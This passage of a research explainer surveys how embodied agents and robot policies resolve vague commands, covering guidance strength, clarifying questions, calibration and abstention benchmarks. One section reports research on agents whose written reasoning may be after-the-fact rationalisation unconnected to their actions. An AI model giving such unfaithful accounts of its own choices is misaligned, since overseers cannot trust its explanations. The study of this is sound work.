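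With this method, average success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark. It rose only from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO Goal, since the ordinary policy already had to use the words there. The clearest test used a real robot arm and four vegetables in the same scene. The ordinary policy successfully handled the right vegetable in 71 of 120 attempts, and the new policy did so in 97.

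Xu and colleagues take almost the opposite approach with APT and deliberately train the instruction-free policy. In the first stage, they mask the text, so the part of the network that produces movements learns only from pictures and actions. In the second, they add layers that process language and train on the commands as well. The idea is that once the network has learned how to move in a given scene, the second stage can teach it what the words add.

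Xu and colleagues compared the methods on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that moves the objects around or asks for a different one. APT's best version averaged 27% success and LangForce 14%. LangForce did especially poorly when only the positions changed, succeeding between 2% and 11% of the time across the four suites. Xu and colleagues suspect that it relied so heavily on the words that it made too little use of the scene. They were comparing a rival's method with their own, so the exact gap deserves some caution. The trade-off makes sense, though, because an agent told exactly which bowl to pick up still has to see where it is.

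Neither method specifies what an agent should do with a vague command. More varied training data might change its default, however, as a side effect of teaching it to follow clear commands. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more demonstrations in scenes where people could ask for several things, so that policies have to use the words. If the training data for the carrot kitchen had equal numbers of requests for cutting, lifting and binning, the instruction-free policy would give each a probability of one third. "Deal with the carrot" would then produce all three about equally often.

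### Turning up the words at run time

Developers can also strengthen the words after training. SIMA 1's run-time adjustment, which compares its scores for each action with and without the command, is called *classifier-free guidance*. The technique comes from image generation, where it makes pictures match their captions more closely. *ACG* (2025) gives the version for policies in terms of probabilities:

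$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a\mid s,c)\propto\pi(a\mid s,c)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s,c)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The fraction is again the one from Bayes' rule, and λ is the same strength setting as before. At λ = 0, the policy is unchanged.

SIMA 1 took the method from an earlier Minecraft agent. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built that agent, *STEVE-1*, by training VPT to reach goals. VPT had already learned from 70,000 hours of video without instructions. They used a very short clip from later in a recording as the goal for the actions that led to it. A separate small network translates typed text into the same form as these goals. They hid the goal in a tenth of training cases so that the agent also learned to act without instructions.

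Lifshitz and colleagues write that even with a goal, the agent often "simply acts according to its prior behavior", which for VPT usually means running around and exploring. With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt as without it. It performed best at a guidance strength of about 5 to 7 and worse above that. SIMA 1 had less to gain from guidance because it already followed instructions fairly well without it.

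Recent gains are smaller still. In *CogACT2* (2026), language guidance raised the success rate of a robot policy trained in tidy scenes and tested in randomised ones from 70.7% to 74.0%. On LIBERO-PRO, success rose from 61.8% to 63.2%, and in familiar tidy scenes guidance made no real difference. These results aren't directly comparable with STEVE-1's, which are counts of collected blocks rather than success rates, but they suggest that guidance now modestly improves policies that already make reasonable use of language.

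To see how far guidance can help an agent follow a command, suppose that without an instruction, the agent in the carrot kitchen cuts the carrot 80% of the time, lifts it 15% and bins it 5%. It learned in training to follow commands imperfectly, so "put the carrot in the bin" raises binning to only 55%. The figures in the table are invented and rounded.

| Command and guidance | Cut | Lift | Bin |
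|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| "Put the carrot in the bin", no guidance | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| "Put the carrot in the bin", λ = 1 | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| "Deal with the carrot", no guidance | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| "Deal with the carrot", λ = 1 | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| "Deal with the carrot", λ = 6 | 62% | 22% | 17% |

For the clear command, the fraction is 0.55/0.05 = 11 for binning and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for cutting. Multiplying each probability by its fraction and rescaling gives binning a 96% probability. For "deal with the carrot", the fractions are 1.2 for binning and 0.975 for cutting, so guidance barely changes the probabilities and the agent still cuts about three times in four. Guidance strengthens the effect of words that favor one option over another, so it can't make up for a command that lacks them.

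Strong guidance can turn a slight bias into a default. The words "deal with" raised the probability of binning from 5% to 6%, perhaps because of a few chance examples in the training data. At a guidance strength of 6, within STEVE-1's best range, that probability rises to 17%, and at 13 binning becomes the agent's most likely choice, although the user never mentioned a bin. This may be one reason performance falls when developers set guidance too high. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a related problem in a robot policy, whose movements can become overly aggressive under strong guidance. Its developers rescale the result to keep it stable.

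People's habits of description can have the same effect. When told to "get wood", the invented agent cloned from free play picked up branches 59% of the time, although it chopped 70% of the time without an instruction. Guidance at a strength of 1 raised the share of branches to 85%. The person typing sees both ways of getting wood as fitting the command equally well, but the agent has learned to associate the command more with branches, and guidance exaggerates the difference.

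A longer prompt can make the agent collect more. STEVE-1 collected 9.2 blocks on average with the prompt "get dirt" and 26.7 with "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". The longer prompt names the task in several ways and also asks for a large amount, and Lifshitz and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. Repetition may simply have made the goal clearer to the network. But "a ton of" also indicates how much dirt the user wants, which "get dirt" leaves out and more guidance on the shorter prompt couldn't supply.

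## Household instructions with details removed

Adding words to STEVE-1's prompt changed how much dirt it collected. Researchers can also remove words from a complete instruction and check whether the agent still gets the same result. ALFRED is well suited to this because every task comes with instructions at two levels of detail and a program that checks the outcome.

### Where ALFRED's instructions came from

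Shridhar and colleagues built ALFRED by generating demonstrations first and then collecting instructions for them. They picked a type of task, an object, a destination and a room, for example heating a potato and leaving it on a counter top in a particular kitchen. They placed the agent and the objects randomly, and a planning program found a sequence of actions that met the task's goal conditions. At least three crowd workers then watched a video of each demonstration, and each wrote step-by-step instructions for a "smart robot" and one goal sentence summing up what the robot should accomplish.

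The workers left out different things. For one bathroom demonstration, one worker's goal was to have a clean rag on the top shelf of a rack, another's was to wash a pink towel and return it to its shelf, and the third wrote only "Clean a red cloth", which omits where the cloth ends up in the demonstration. Six of ALFRED's seven task types end with the agent putting something somewhere, so an agent cloned from these demonstrations should learn to put a clean cloth away even when the instruction doesn't mention it. That default would come from the researchers' choice of task types.

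Shridhar and colleagues also tried to prevent agents from inferring the task from the room alone. Their sampling program favoured objects and destinations that were still rare in the dataset, to weaken strategies such as "ignoring the language input and always executing a common task".

The original agent, a small network trained only on these demonstrations, succeeded too rarely to show much about how agents handle vague commands. In rooms it knew from training, it completed 2.4% of validation tasks when given both the goal sentence and the step-by-step instructions, 2.3% with only the instructions, 0.1% with only the goal sentence, and none with no language. People using the same controls in unfamiliar rooms completed 91%. The goal-only result mostly shows that the network couldn't work out the steps for itself.

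The researchers learned more by moving the agent along a demonstration and letting it take over for a single step. Without language, its score for reaching the right place fell from 49% to 28%, but its score for heating barely changed, going from 85% to 87%. Like the agent at the cutting board, an agent holding a potato at a microwave hardly needs to be told what to do next.

### Shortening the instructions

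Later agents are good enough for the experiment to work. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced EB-ALFRED and tested pretrained models on it. GPT-4o completed 56.3% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 64.0%. Those figures aren't comparable with the 2.4%, because the newer agents choose from a written list of 171 to 298 actions that names the objects they can use, so they don't have to steer or mark pixels.

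GPT-4o did slightly better, at 58.0%, when the researchers removed the pictures. So when a command leaves out a detail, an EB-ALFRED agent may rely less on the visible scene than SIMA does. It can get the missing detail from the action list, the language model's general knowledge, or the ten worked examples in its prompt. Without those examples, success on the basic tasks fell to about 40%.

VagueBench uses the same evaluation framework. Qu and colleagues took ALFRED instructions and had an AI agent estimate how much of each one was redundant. Human annotators kept the instructions that had words they could remove without changing the task. Three annotators then had to agree independently that each shortened version was still clear and described the same task. This left 1,303 pairs of original and shortened instructions, about half set in kitchens.

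Qu and colleagues tested six agents on both versions. Four are vision-language models used directly as planners. The other two, ProgPrompt and ReAct, organise how a model works. ProgPrompt has the model write a short program, while ReAct has it alternate between reasoning and acting. An empty plan is a reply that contains no actions.

| Agent | Success, full | Success, short | Empty plans, full | Empty plans, short |
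|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.5% | 10.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 28.4% | 10.7% | 18.0% |
| ProgPrompt | 40.8% | 35.2% | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| InternVL-3-78B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4% | 29.9% | 15.4% | 21.6% |
| ReAct | 31.0% | 25.9% | 0% | 0% |

Success fell for every agent, by 7.97 percentage points on average. The loss relative to each agent's original score averaged 19.65%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others are no longer near the frontier, so current models may well lose less.

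Qu and colleagues argue that larger models depend more on the extra words. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the relative loss was 4.2% for the smallest model they tested, 10.9% for the middle one and 34.7% for the largest. But the smallest completed only 1.9% of the full instructions, so its score had little room to fall. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since Qwen2-VL-72B, which is the same size as the largest, lost only about 16%.

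### Which missing details hurt

The benchmark sorts the changes into four categories (objects, procedure, constraints and prior knowledge) and nine subtypes. Qu and colleagues don't name the model behind their results by subtype, but the figures fit only Qwen2.5-VL-72B, because every subtype shows a loss of at least 14 points and no other agent lost more than 9.6 points overall. The changes below are in percentage points.

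| Category | What the short version drops or changes | Success, full | Change in success | Change in empty plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Attributes such as colour | 35.6% | −16.3 | +12.8 |
| Objects | A direct name for the object | 33.3% | −20.3 | +5.8 |
| Objects | An exact number | 40.0% | −24.0 | +20.0 |
| Procedure | A verb, swapped for an equivalent one | 40.9% | −15.0 | +5.8 |
| Procedure | The method, such as "with the microwave" | 36.8% | −22.1 | +7.4 |
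| Procedure | Where to fetch the object from | 61.9% | −14.2 | +7.6 |
| Constraints | Part of the description of the destination | 39.5% | −18.6 | +4.6 |
| Prior knowledge | An obvious step, such as "pick up the knife" | 39.1% | −15.2 | +3.3 |
| Prior knowledge | A reminder of something seen earlier | 40.0% | −25.0 | +20.0 |

The two largest losses are the least certain. The round percentages suggest about 25 pairs for missing numbers and 20 for missing reminders, so each loss amounts to only five or six tasks.

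In the verb row, replacing a verb with an equivalent removed no information, yet it caused about as large a loss as deleting an obvious step or a colour. Some of those instructions also had other changes, which may explain part of the loss. Still, Qwen2.5-VL-72B seems to have been affected partly by unfamiliar wording, not just by missing detail. Losses also grew with the number of types of change, from 11.84% for one to 40% for four or more.

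### When the agent produces no plan

For four of the six agents, the rate of empty plans rose by nearly as much as the success rate fell, or by more. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.6 percentage points, and its rate of empty plans rose by 8.6 points. Empty plans could account for much of the loss, though the two changes may not come from the same runs.

Neither a strong prior nor a preference would lead an agent to do nothing. In the berries and deer example, an agent told to "get some food" picks berries if it has a nine-to-one prior for berries or if it prefers them. When an agent does nothing, the shortened command has apparently failed to start any plan, so there is no choice between berries and deer to explain.

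An empty plan can also come at the end of a run. Yang and colleagues attribute empty plans to the model wrongly assuming that the task is complete, and their software ends the run when one appears. An agent told "Clean a red cloth" might wash the cloth, leave it in the sink and return an empty plan because it has finished, which would be a default about when to stop. Qu and colleagues' figures don't separate these runs from those in which the agent never moved.

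How an agent fails also depends on how developers organise it. ReAct never gave an empty plan, but it still lost 5.1 points, and its faulty planner outputs rose by more than a third. Some agents act, but on the wrong object. When Qu and colleagues cut "in the sink" from an instruction to wash a cabbage, the agent chose something with a similar function, such as the faucet, instead of the sink. This error is closer to what one would expect from an agent with a strong default.

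### Telling the agent not to assume

Qu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding three rules to the prompt. Under these rules, the agent should focus on the target object and its final state, assume no attributes or constraints that the instruction doesn't mention, and ignore background information, such as an object's earlier state, unless the task requires it.

With these rules, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's relative loss on the short commands fell from 34.73% to 11.29%, which implies that its success rate on them rose from 28.4% to about 35.5%. Its success rate on the full instructions fell from 43.5% to 40.0%, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing of the gap between the two rates.

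The rule against assumptions forbids the agent from inventing requirements, such as deciding that only the blue cup will do when the user just said "cup". The agent still needs defaults, because an agent told to heat bread has to choose some way of heating it. The researchers tested the three rules together, so the gain doesn't establish that the model had been adding requirements of this kind. The gain could equally have come from the reminder to reach the final state, which might make the agent less likely to stop early.

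### One hidden end state

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* that task success measures a whole system and doesn't isolate what language contributed. VagueBench largely avoids this problem because only the words differ within a pair. But it can still score an agent's default choice wrongly if the success check requires the end state of the full instruction.

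In one of its pairs, "Cook the tomato in the microwave, put it on the counter by the sink" becomes "Cook the tomato and place it by the sink". For heating tasks without slicing, ALFRED tests whether an object of the right kind is hot, whether one is on a counter top, and whether the same object is both. Suppose that the kitchen also has a working stove and a small table beside the sink, and that the check counts food as hot only if it has been in the microwave.

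| What the agent does | Satisfies the short command? | Original conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Microwaves the tomato, puts it on the counter by the sink | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Microwaves it, puts it on the table by the sink | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Fries it, puts it on the counter by the sink | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Microwaves it, puts it on a counter across the room | No | 3 of 3 |
| Returns an empty plan at once | No | 0 of 3 |

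The agent with the table and the agent with the frying pan both do what the user said but fail the test. The agent that ignores "by the sink" passes because ALFRED's test accepts any countertop. An agent that can't ask the user can't find out which result the test requires.

The annotators' checks were supposed to exclude such kitchens. If the checks worked, VagueBench mainly measures how much agents depend on redundant words. If the checks missed some, then some of the recorded losses occurred because agents chose reasonable defaults that differed from the original instructions.

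In at least one of Qu and colleagues' robot tests, the removed words may have been needed to identify the right objects. When Qu and colleagues shortened "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" to "put the earphones on the table", the robot succeeded in one trial out of ten, down from five. It often picked the wrong objects, which they attributed partly to objects looking alike.

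Partial-credit scores from the simulator suggest that agents didn't fail mainly by choosing reasonable alternatives. An agent that microwaves the tomato but leaves it on the table still meets one condition, so such failures should lower the share of completed subgoals less than they lower the success rate. The two fell by almost the same amount, 8.07 and 7.97 points on average, which is more consistent with agents achieving little or nothing than with agents finishing the job differently. However, tasks with only one condition offer no partial credit, and runs that would have failed anyway may also have completed fewer subgoals.

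The gap was wider for commands like "put the cup back", where the destination may really be open. Success on these commands fell by 25 points and completed subgoals by 17.9, so some of the agents may have put the cup somewhere sensible. The evidence is weak, with only about 20 pairs, and confirming this would require checking where the cups ended up.

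## Builders that can ask instead of guessing

The agents in VagueBench could not ask where the cup belonged. IGLU's organisers wanted builders that could ask, so they collected examples of people deciding whether to ask a question. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a "silent" builder, which has to follow instructions without asking questions, from an "interactive" one, which can question the architect when it is uncertain. The organisers thought the interactive builder was too difficult for the first competition and left it for later ones.

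### The IGLU task, step by step

In a full game, only the architect can see the target structure. The architect types an instruction, and the builder either carries it out or asks a question. The architect then looks at the result and types the next instruction, and they repeat this until the structure is complete. In *IDAT*, Mohanty and colleagues report 127 completed games, with a median length of 16 minutes. The people playing the builder asked 126 questions in response to 811 instructions.

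These games were slow to collect, so the organisers switched to a shorter procedure. One crowd worker received a half-finished structure, built whatever they liked for a minute, and wrote an instruction that would let somebody else make the same change. A second worker either carried out the instruction or marked it as unclear. Workers who marked it as unclear also had to write a clarifying question (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022, *Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding*).

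The instructions therefore describe something the writer had already built, much like the descriptions SIMA's players wrote after playing freely. The writer knew which colour they had used and could easily forget that the reader didn't. Each instruction also has one recorded result, even if its wording allows several.

For the 2022 competition, Kiseleva and colleagues divided the work into separate problems. One program decides *when to ask*, by predicting whether an instruction is sufficient. If it isn't, a program works out *what to ask*. A separately trained builder handles *how to build*. The organisers hoped somebody would later combine the parts, so the builder would start work only once the instruction was clear.

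### What people found unclear

Workers marked 1,056 of 8,136 instructions (13%) as unclear. Most of their questions were about the colour of the blocks, the direction, the number of blocks, or which existing blocks to change. For example, one instruction was to destroy the three stacked red blocks on the east side, but the worker saw a stack of four and asked which three to destroy.

The true share of underspecified instructions could be quite different from 13%. Some workers may have filled a gap without noticing it, and people often disagree about which instructions are unclear. Each label records whether one person chose to ask, so a program trained on the labels learns when people tend to ask, which may not match when an instruction is missing details.

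The three best teams averaged a macro F1 score of 0.76 for deciding when to ask. This score counts both misses and false alarms, gives clear and unclear instructions equal weight, and has a maximum of 1. A program that labelled every instruction clear would label 87% of the test set correctly, but its macro F1 would be 0.47. The organisers' baseline, built on an older language model called BERT, had already reached 0.732.

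To choose what to ask, the programs ranked a pool of questions that people had written. A program scored 1 if it ranked the recorded question first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The top three teams averaged 0.58, compared with 0.341 for a keyword-matching baseline. The scores may understate how useful the programs' choices were, because a different but equally sensible question counted as a mistake.

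### Builders that have to guess

The builders did much worse. They were scored by F1, which compares the blocks an agent added or removed with those it should have added or removed. The winning agent scored 0.254, the next two 0.178 and 0.156, and the organisers' baseline 0.150. Mohanty and colleagues also had people play with the agents and compare them in pairs, and found that none of the agents completed the tasks. When agents are this weak, a block of the wrong colour may be a mistake rather than a sign of the agent's default colour.

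One player did describe behavior that sounds like a default, reporting that the second-placed agent, MHB-Pegasus, "kept building in the middle" and ignored the locations in the instructions. The overall reward, which ignores location, doesn't explain this. In MHB-Pegasus, a language model turns the instruction into a list of block positions, a fixed program orders them, and a part trained by reinforcement learning places each block. In the baseline that MHB-Pegasus was adapted from, the placing part earned less reward the further a block was from its assigned position. If MHB-Pegasus kept that reward, the habit of building in the middle more likely came from the language model, which had learned positions from people's building. That is a lot to infer from one comment, but researchers could check it by reading the language model's list of positions.

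IGLU's builders can't ask questions, so if the program that decides when to ask lets an unclear instruction through, the builder has to guess. Suppose architects who forget to specify a colour want blue 30% of the time and each of the other five colours 14% of the time. If blocks of the wrong colour earn nothing, the builder's best policy in these cases is to always use blue, even though it will be wrong 70% of the time. An observer could easily mistake this policy for a preference for blue.

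### A model that chooses between building and asking

Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022), in *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, built one network that can either act or ask. They used 509 earlier conversations between human architects and builders in Minecraft and sorted the builders' 4,904 messages into eight types. In about 19% of the messages, builders asked about an instruction ("What color?"), and in 5% they asked about the task as a whole ("What are we building?"). In another 21%, they checked whether work they had already done was right ("Is this the cross you wanted?").

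The network takes the conversation and a 3D map of the blocks as input. It outputs probabilities for the location, the colour and the type of action. The action types are placing a block, removing one, stopping, asking a question, and sending some other message, so asking is an alternative to building. The network only predicts when to ask and doesn't write the question.

Shi and colleagues also trained a simpler version that only decides whether to build, ask or send another message, without building anything. The table compares both versions with what the human builder did at the same point.

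| Human builder | Version | Model builds | Model asks | Model sends another message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built (1,616 cases) | Decision only | 93.8% | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Built (1,616 cases) | Decision and building | 82.6% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| Asked (163 cases) | Decision only | 22.1% | 63.8% | 14.1% |
| Asked (163 cases) | Decision and building | 8.6% | 60.9% | 30.5% |
| Sent another message (366 cases) | Decision only | 35.8% | 36.9% | 27.3% |
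| Sent another message (366 cases) | Decision and building | 25.5% | 47.1% | 31.5% |

The decision-only version matched the human's choice 80.1% of the time and the combined version 72.3%, while a program that always built would have matched 75.3% of the time. Only about a third of the decision-only version's questions came at points where the human had also asked for clarification. Some of the others may still have been reasonable, because the "another message" group includes the questions that checked finished work. Learning to ask also seems to have made the network worse at building, since its score fell from 35.0 to 28.4 out of 100.

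This is a small, early model, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what agents can do now. But its training shows how developers can change an agent's threshold for asking without meaning to. The training data had 3,709 cases of building and only 437 of asking, so Shi and colleagues sampled them to balance the types. If the balance was exact, this multiplied the odds of asking rather than building by about 8.5. Where people ask one time in ten and otherwise build, the network would learn that asking and building are about equally likely.

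### When a question is worth asking

How sure should a builder be before it goes ahead without asking? Suppose a wrong guess costs 1, a question costs *c* on the same scale, and the architect's answer settles the matter. If the builder's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The builder should ask when

$$1-p>c$$

Suppose the architect types "build a red tower", and the builder estimates from past games that the probability of the architect wanting a height of 3 blocks is 0.5, of 4 is 0.3, and of 5 is 0.2. A wrong guess has a penalty of 1, and a question has a penalty of 0.2, perhaps because it interrupts the architect. The best guess is 3, which is wrong half the time, so guessing has an average penalty of 0.5 and the builder should ask. If the probability of 3 blocks were 0.9 instead, the average penalty for guessing would be only 0.1 and the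 builder should go ahead without asking.

The decision also depends on how bad a wrong guess is. If the architect can easily correct the tower, the penalty for each missing or extra block might be only 0.25. With the original probabilities, a tower of 3 is off by 0.7 blocks on average, so the expected penalty for guessing is 0.175, now slightly less than the penalty for asking. This may be why human builders so often built something first and then asked whether it was right.

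The same reasoning helps the builder choose what to ask. Suppose the command is just "build a tower", and the penalty is 0.2 for each question and 1 for a tower with any mistakes. The builder's best guess is right with probability 0.4 for the colour and, independently, 0.9 for the height. Guessing both has an expected penalty of 0.64. Asking about the colour and guessing the height reduces this to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, while asking two separate questions gives 0.4. The builder should therefore ask about the colour and guess the height.

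In this rule, *p* is the probability that the user will be satisfied, which can be very different from the probability the agent assigns to its next action. An agent facing forty similar trees might assign each a probability of 1/40, but if the user doesn't care which one it chops down, any choice is right and *p* is close to 1. Shi and colleagues mention navigation agents that learn to ask when they are uncertain about their next action. An agent that used this method for "chop down a tree" could ask unnecessary questions about which tree to choose.

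### When the agent is wrong about its own uncertainty

The agent has to use its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. An agent is *calibrated* if the guesses it gives a probability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The table shows what happens with the red tower when the agent isn't calibrated. The penalty is still 0.2 for asking a question and 1 for building to any wrong height.

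| Agent's estimate of *p* | True *p* | What the agent does | Cost per 100 commands | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Asks | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Guesses | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Guesses | 50 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Asks | 20 | 10 |

The overconfident agent in the third row follows the rule but still builds 50 wrong towers, because it predicts only 10 will be wrong. The underconfident agent in the last row asks unnecessary questions, which is a smaller loss here.

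Reinforcement learning can make an agent overconfident in this way. In the earlier "get wood" example, the cloned agent chopped the tree 70% of the time, as the players did. If those shares reflect what users want and the agent uses them to estimate *p*, its best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, so it should ask. After training on reward alone, the agent might go to the chest almost every time. If it still estimated *p* from its action probabilities, that estimate would give it almost no reason to ask, even though users would be just as divided as before.

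IGLU's scores don't test for this problem. They count whether a program made the right decision, without checking whether its probabilities were accurate.

### How often recent models hold back

Yeke and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of commands that a robot shouldn't simply carry out, and paired each command with one of 1,250 still images from five robot datasets. Another model judged whether the tested model's reply was a plan of action or an abstention, which includes questions and refusals. The table shows how often each model abstained in four of the eight categories and overall.

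| Model | Several objects fit | Object or place left open | Depends on user's taste | Object absent | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 75.2% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.8% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 47.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 60.3% | 31.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 19.3% | 16.9% | 10.4% | 12.9% |
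| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 23.2% | 9.2% |

The other four categories are impossible actions, actions that need senses or abilities the robot lacks, contradictory instructions, and instructions based on a false assumption, such as a command to turn off a monitor that is already off.

All six models were least likely to abstain when several objects fit the description. GPT-5.4 received 420 such instructions and acted on every one. Yeke and colleagues had a model sort GPT-5.4's failures, and in the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one plausible target without asking. Language-model agents that operate computers also often make assumptions instead of asking.

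Extra reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning turned off and 9.8% at the highest setting. On instructions that left the object or place open, its abstention rate fell from 17.7% to 5.1%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more deliberation may help a model construct a plausible plan instead of recognising that it shouldn't act.

Changing the prompt made a much bigger difference. In the standard prompt, the researchers told models to "be concise and action-oriented" and to say what they would do to complete the task. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 15.4% of a sample of 1,000 instructions. When the researchers added that abstaining was acceptable and listed when to do it, the rate rose to 88.3%. For Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, it rose from 18.2% to 90.8%.

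This doesn't necessarily mean the models got better at recognising problems, because every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention and a model that refused everything would score 100%. To find out whether the new prompt also caused needless questions, researchers would have to include clear instructions, as IGLU did. The models also saw single images and had no chance to act and correct themselves, so their abstention rates in a game could be quite different.

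### What is known about SIMA 2

The SIMA Team writes in *SIMA 2* that the agent can ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, but gives no examples and doesn't report how often the agent asks them.

The closest demonstration is a game of 21 questions, in which the user thinks of an object in the virtual world and the agent has to identify it. SIMA 2, working with the larger Gemini Pro model, explored the area, asked questions and used the answers to find the object. This shows that the combined system can ask useful questions when asking is the task, but not whether SIMA 2, told to "get some food", would stop to ask if the user wanted berries or venison.

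SIMA 2's training may not have given it much reason to ask questions. The dialogue that Gemini Pro added to its training examples may include some clarifying questions, although the team doesn't list them among the skills covered. None of the rewards the team describes for reinforcement learning is for asking a question. If nobody answers the agent during reinforcement learning, a question only uses up time, so the agent would learn to guess even when a real user would be happy to answer.

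### What a question reveals about a default

A builder that asks "which color?" has in some way detected that the colour is missing, but it may simply have learned to ask whenever an instruction contains no colour word. Whether a command is underspecified depends on the scene as well as the wording, so a better sign would be a builder that, when told to destroy two purple blocks, asks which ones if there are five but not if there are only two.

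A builder that doesn't ask may have missed the gap, or it may have noticed the gap and guessed anyway because it was overconfident, had learned to avoid questions, or had no way to ask. Training and prompting shape how uncertain it must be before it asks, as they shape its other defaults. So when GPT-5.4 picks the wooden block on the right without asking, the lack of a question isn't evidence that it prefers that block.

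A threshold for asking that depended on which option the agent was about to choose would be more suggestive of a preference. Suppose a builder asks about the colour when its best guess is green but not when it is blue, although both guesses are equally likely to be right and equally bad if wrong. The builder may prefer blue, or it may have copied people who rarely asked about blue. Telling it that the user wants green would help check. If it then builds in green, the blue was probably a guess about what the user wanted. If it keeps using blue even though it can understand the answer and has green blocks, a mistaken guess about the user's wishes no longer explains its choice.

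## Defaults inherited from a language model

Abi Raad and colleagues trained SIMA 1's language encoder, the part that turns a command into numbers, from scratch on annotated gameplay recordings, although its vision components had already learned from other images and video. *SIMA 2* explains that this restricted the agent to the vocabulary of those annotations. If no annotation mentioned tomatoes, SIMA 1 could not infer a colour from the word.

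SIMA 2 started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model already trained on large amounts of text and images. It follows commands in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay training used only English instructions, and it treats an axe emoji and a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. So when a command leaves something out, SIMA 2 can draw on what Gemini learned before the gameplay training.

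SIMA 2's developers mixed some of Gemini's original training material with the gameplay so that the model wouldn't forget what it knew. After both stages of training, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% below the original model on a coding benchmark, 15.4% below in mathematics and 19.5% below in science. Many of Gemini's assumptions about vague commands plausibly survived too, although these benchmarks don't measure them.

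### Inference or default

In one demonstration, a user told SIMA 2 to "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato". In reasoning that the user doesn't see, the agent first wrote that the description pointed to "the red house down the street on the right". It then told the user what it was going to do and walked to that house.

Gemini supplied the knowledge that ripe tomatoes are red, but the agent chose the red house because of the user's words. Suppose the street also has a blue house, which the agent would visit nine times as often as the red one without a command. If people are a hundred times as likely to say "ripe tomato" when they mean the red house as when they mean the blue one, Bayes' rule gives odds of about eleven to one for red.

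SIMA 2 again used inference to recognise the drawing as a tree, but its decision to chop the tree down was different, because "in an appropriate way" fits climbing the tree or sitting in its shade about as well. If the game allowed all three actions, the agent had to rely on its prior to choose between them. In a game where players can only chop trees, the command would have left no choice to make.

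If chopping was a default, it could have come from Gemini's general knowledge, since a lot of writing about survival games treats trees as a source of wood, or from gameplay, where players often chop trees. Giving the agent a sketch of a chair might show which, because in most writing people sit on chairs, whereas one of the example tasks in *SIMA 2* is "purchase a chair".

### A written reason may not be the cause

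SIMA 2 wrote its sentence about the red house first and could use it when choosing its next actions, so the sentence may well have guided the agent there. But the agent also had the command and the picture, and might have gone to the red house without writing the sentence.

The way SIMA 2 learned to write its reasoning is another reason for doubt. Gemini Pro wrote the training examples after the actions had been taken, to fit both the scene and the actions. Such examples teach an agent to write plausible reasons for what it does, and it could learn this even if the reasons had no influence on its actions.

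Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose. They compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The later version often planned a path closer to the human driver's even when its written reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. They also point out that reasoning can match the scene and the action perfectly and still be a rationalisation.

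A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the action changes. In one example from *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), a robot policy wrote a false statement about its grasp. Correcting the statement and the accompanying intention made little difference to the robot's movements. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the results of its actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

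Researchers could run the same test on SIMA 2 by replacing "red house" with "blue house" in its reasoning and leaving the command unchanged. If the agent then walked to the blue house, the reasoning text would have guided it. Without such a test, even an agent that wrote "I like wood" before chopping a tree would give only weak evidence that it prefers wood.

### Games that SIMA 2 had not trained on

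The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in two games left out of its training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 managed only two kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something right next to it.

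Experienced gamers who had never played these games also struggled. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 32% of the time on a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% on a sample from MineDojo. The team warns against comparing these figures too closely with the agent's, because people more often ran out of time, whereas agents explored badly.

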